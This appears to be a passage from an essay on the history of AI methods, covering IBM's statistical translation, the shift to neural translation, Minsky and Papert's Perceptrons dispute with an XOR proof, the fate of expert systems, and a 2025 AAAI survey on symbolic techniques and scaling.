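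In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tried to translate without rules of grammar. They estimated probabilities from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their method looks for the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e). The first factor measures how likely the English is, and the second how likely the French would be as its translation. With invented numbers for "Il a soif":

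| English candidate | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has thirst | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| He is thirsty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| He is hungry | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

"He has thirst" matches the French word for word but is unlikely English, while "He is hungry" is good English with the wrong meaning. The product is highest for "He is thirsty".

In a 1993 evaluation for the US defence research agency, IBM's statistical translation program, Candide, scored 0.58 for fluency, compared with 0.54 for Systran, a rule-based program. But Candide preserved less of the meaning, scoring 0.67 to Systran's 0.74. This was a trade-off between fluency and accuracy on the same task, but it may be weak evidence about statistical translation in general, because Systran had had some twenty-five years of development and Candide only a few. By 2007 Google had replaced Systran with its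 own statistical program.

Google began to switch to neural translation in 2016, using a recurrent network with attention. It reported that people found about 60 per cent fewer errors on average in the neural translations of selected sentences than in the statistical ones. The transformer followed a year later and scored higher still on standard tests.

The early neural systems seemed to pay for this with a need for far more data. Koehn and Knowles, whose 2017 study also produced the mistranslation about souls, trained both kinds of system on different amounts of text. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a person's:

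| Training text | Phrase counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.4 million words | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| About 386 million words | 28.4 | 31.1 |

In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that much of this weakness came from poor settings. Their network slightly outperformed a phrase-based system after training on about 100,000 words, once they had reduced the vocabulary, strengthened the protection against memorising the training text and made other changes. They worked on a different language pair, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But their result shows that a network doesn't need millions of words to beat a phrase-based system, so the trade-off view is wrong about this loss.

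Readers can also no longer rely on bad English to spot a mistranslation, and this loss has proved harder to reverse. Accuracy could still catch up with fluency, but until it does, each gain in fluency makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

### Do the opposites belong together?

Minsky thought it was a mistake to ask which approach was best. He called numerical networks "inherently deficient" in reasoning, and he thought logical systems were just as deficient because they couldn't represent the uncertain and approximate connections that people use to come up with ideas. His best argument is that a system with several ways of representing a problem can switch to another when one gets stuck. He therefore recommended modelling AI on biology instead of physics, since the brain contains many specialised parts and doesn't run on a few simple laws.

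Others have described the same history in Hegelian terms. Symbolic AI is the thesis, systems that learn from data are the antithesis, and a future synthesis will preserve something of both while changing them. This explains why each side seems strong where the other is weak. But the two sides did not really come one after the other. Claude Shannon was already generating text from word statistics in the 1940s, but researchers lacked the data and computing power to take this further. The synthesis is also only a prediction, and it will not happen if larger networks turn out to be enough by themselves.

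Some of Minsky's more specific claims have not lasted. He argued that the networks of his time could not handle parsing or recursion, essentially because they lacked an adequate short-term memory. Transformers now do a good deal of both and can keep intermediate results in the text they write. In 1988 he and Seymour Papert had also predicted that networks trained by following the slope of the error would not scale up to large problems, which was badly wrong. Minsky's general claim has held up better, because solvers and proof checkers still provide guarantees that networks don't. Rothschild thinks language models vindicate networks as machinery but also show the value of a symbolic medium, in their case ordinary language.

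### How much did Perceptrons decide?

If funding and fashion determined which approach researchers tried, the order of events is poor evidence of which one was better. The dispute over Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is the main test case. One limitation associated with the book concerns "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with weights v and w and bias b comes on if its total is above zero, so it would need:

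```
only first input on       v + b > 0
only second input on      w + b > 0
neither on                b ≤ 0
both on                   v + w + b ≤ 0
```

Adding the first two lines gives v + w + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives v + w + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy both. Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons whose feature detectors are each connected to only part of the input. For example, a perceptron can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to all the inputs.

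Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert nevertheless expected that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", though they did not prove this.

Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the view of neural networks as a dead end arose as symbolic AI became an institution with its own authority and control over resources. According to this official history, the book *Perceptrons* showed that networks were a dead end, and researchers rightly gave them up. Researchers at the time read the book's results in different ways, and people rewrote the official history when networks revived in the late 1980s.

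Papert (1988) mocks the rewritten version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which the artificial sister's followers, Minsky and Papert, try to kill the natural sister so that the artificial one can keep the research money. Minsky attributes the decline of neural networks to the rapid progress of symbolic programs in the 1960s, which outclassed them, and to networks needing more computing power and memory than was available. He was not neutral, but his explanation can be checked with a rough calculation.

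Hinton's 1986 family network had about 600 weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, and Hinton used 100 examples and 1,500 passes:

```
600 × 6 × 100 × 1,500  =  540 million operations
```

Training the family network would have taken under a minute at ten million operations a second, a speed within reach of the fastest computers of 1970. So hardware can't explain why nobody trained something like it in the early 1970s. Paul Werbos described the essential method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. A more open-minded field might have had backpropagation ten years earlier. But the network that won the 2012 image contest needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine some 1,600 years. Today's language models could not have arrived much sooner, however popular networks had been.

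Funders also had less evidence to guide them than later histories suggest. The Computing Research Association's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) notes that the successor to a dominant approach is often obvious only in retrospect.

### Where the expert systems went

The later decline of symbolic AI was also less complete than its loss of popularity suggests. Senator explains that expert systems failed as stand-alone products, but their techniques became part of ordinary software. Oracle's database system, for instance, gained rule-based processing. The commercial setbacks did not make rule-based inference less sound. Companies that sold empty expert-system programs struggled because customers had to add the knowledge themselves, which was the main cost. Specialised AI workstations lost out to much cheaper general-purpose ones.

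Interest in language models may have grown faster than merit alone can explain. Senator counted the papers at a leading AI conference whose titles mentioned them and found 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He expects a boom like this to end with people becoming disillusioned, with people gradually learning what the technology is good for, or with the technology transforming the world as promised. He hopes for the second outcome, with large models becoming one more tool for developers.

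The comparison with expert systems has a weakness. An expert system did one narrow job, so it fitted easily inside a larger program. A language model can do many jobs and call other programs, so ordinary software may instead become a component of a system built around the model.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of the field. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

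The published result is about something else. Respondents estimated the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". AAAI gives this description instead of the question's full wording. The estimates were:

| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | 24.8% |
| At least 50%, but under 75% | 37.0% |
| 25% or less | 38.2% |

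AAAI doesn't report how many people answered zero, so these figures can't show how many thought networks alone would suffice. Only slightly over 55 per cent of respondents, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. The 61.8 per cent who chose at least half were about 160 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. It is also unclear what half would mean. AlphaZero has a network, a search procedure and the rules of chess, and there is no obvious way to express that as a percentage.

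A separate survey question dealt more directly with the dispute over the Bitter Lesson. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs.

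Later results count against the higher estimates, at least for mathematics. Within months of the survey, language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. But these results don't show that networks succeeded on their own, because programs that check answers help train reasoning models. They also don't settle the question about scaling, because reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new training method as well as a way to use more computing power.

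The survey also shows how far standards have shifted since the logic programs. Only 37.4 per cent of those who answered the reasoning questions thought a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning. As Kuhn would have expected, people with different standards disagree about a language model that usually gets the right answer: it has lost nothing essential for those who don't require that guarantee, but it has lost the main thing for someone who verifies aircraft software.

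The respondents' pessimism about factual accuracy has held up so far. Around 60 per cent disagreed that the problem would soon be solved, and in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 still gave wrong answers to 22 per cent of the questions in Artificial Analysis's deliberately difficult test.
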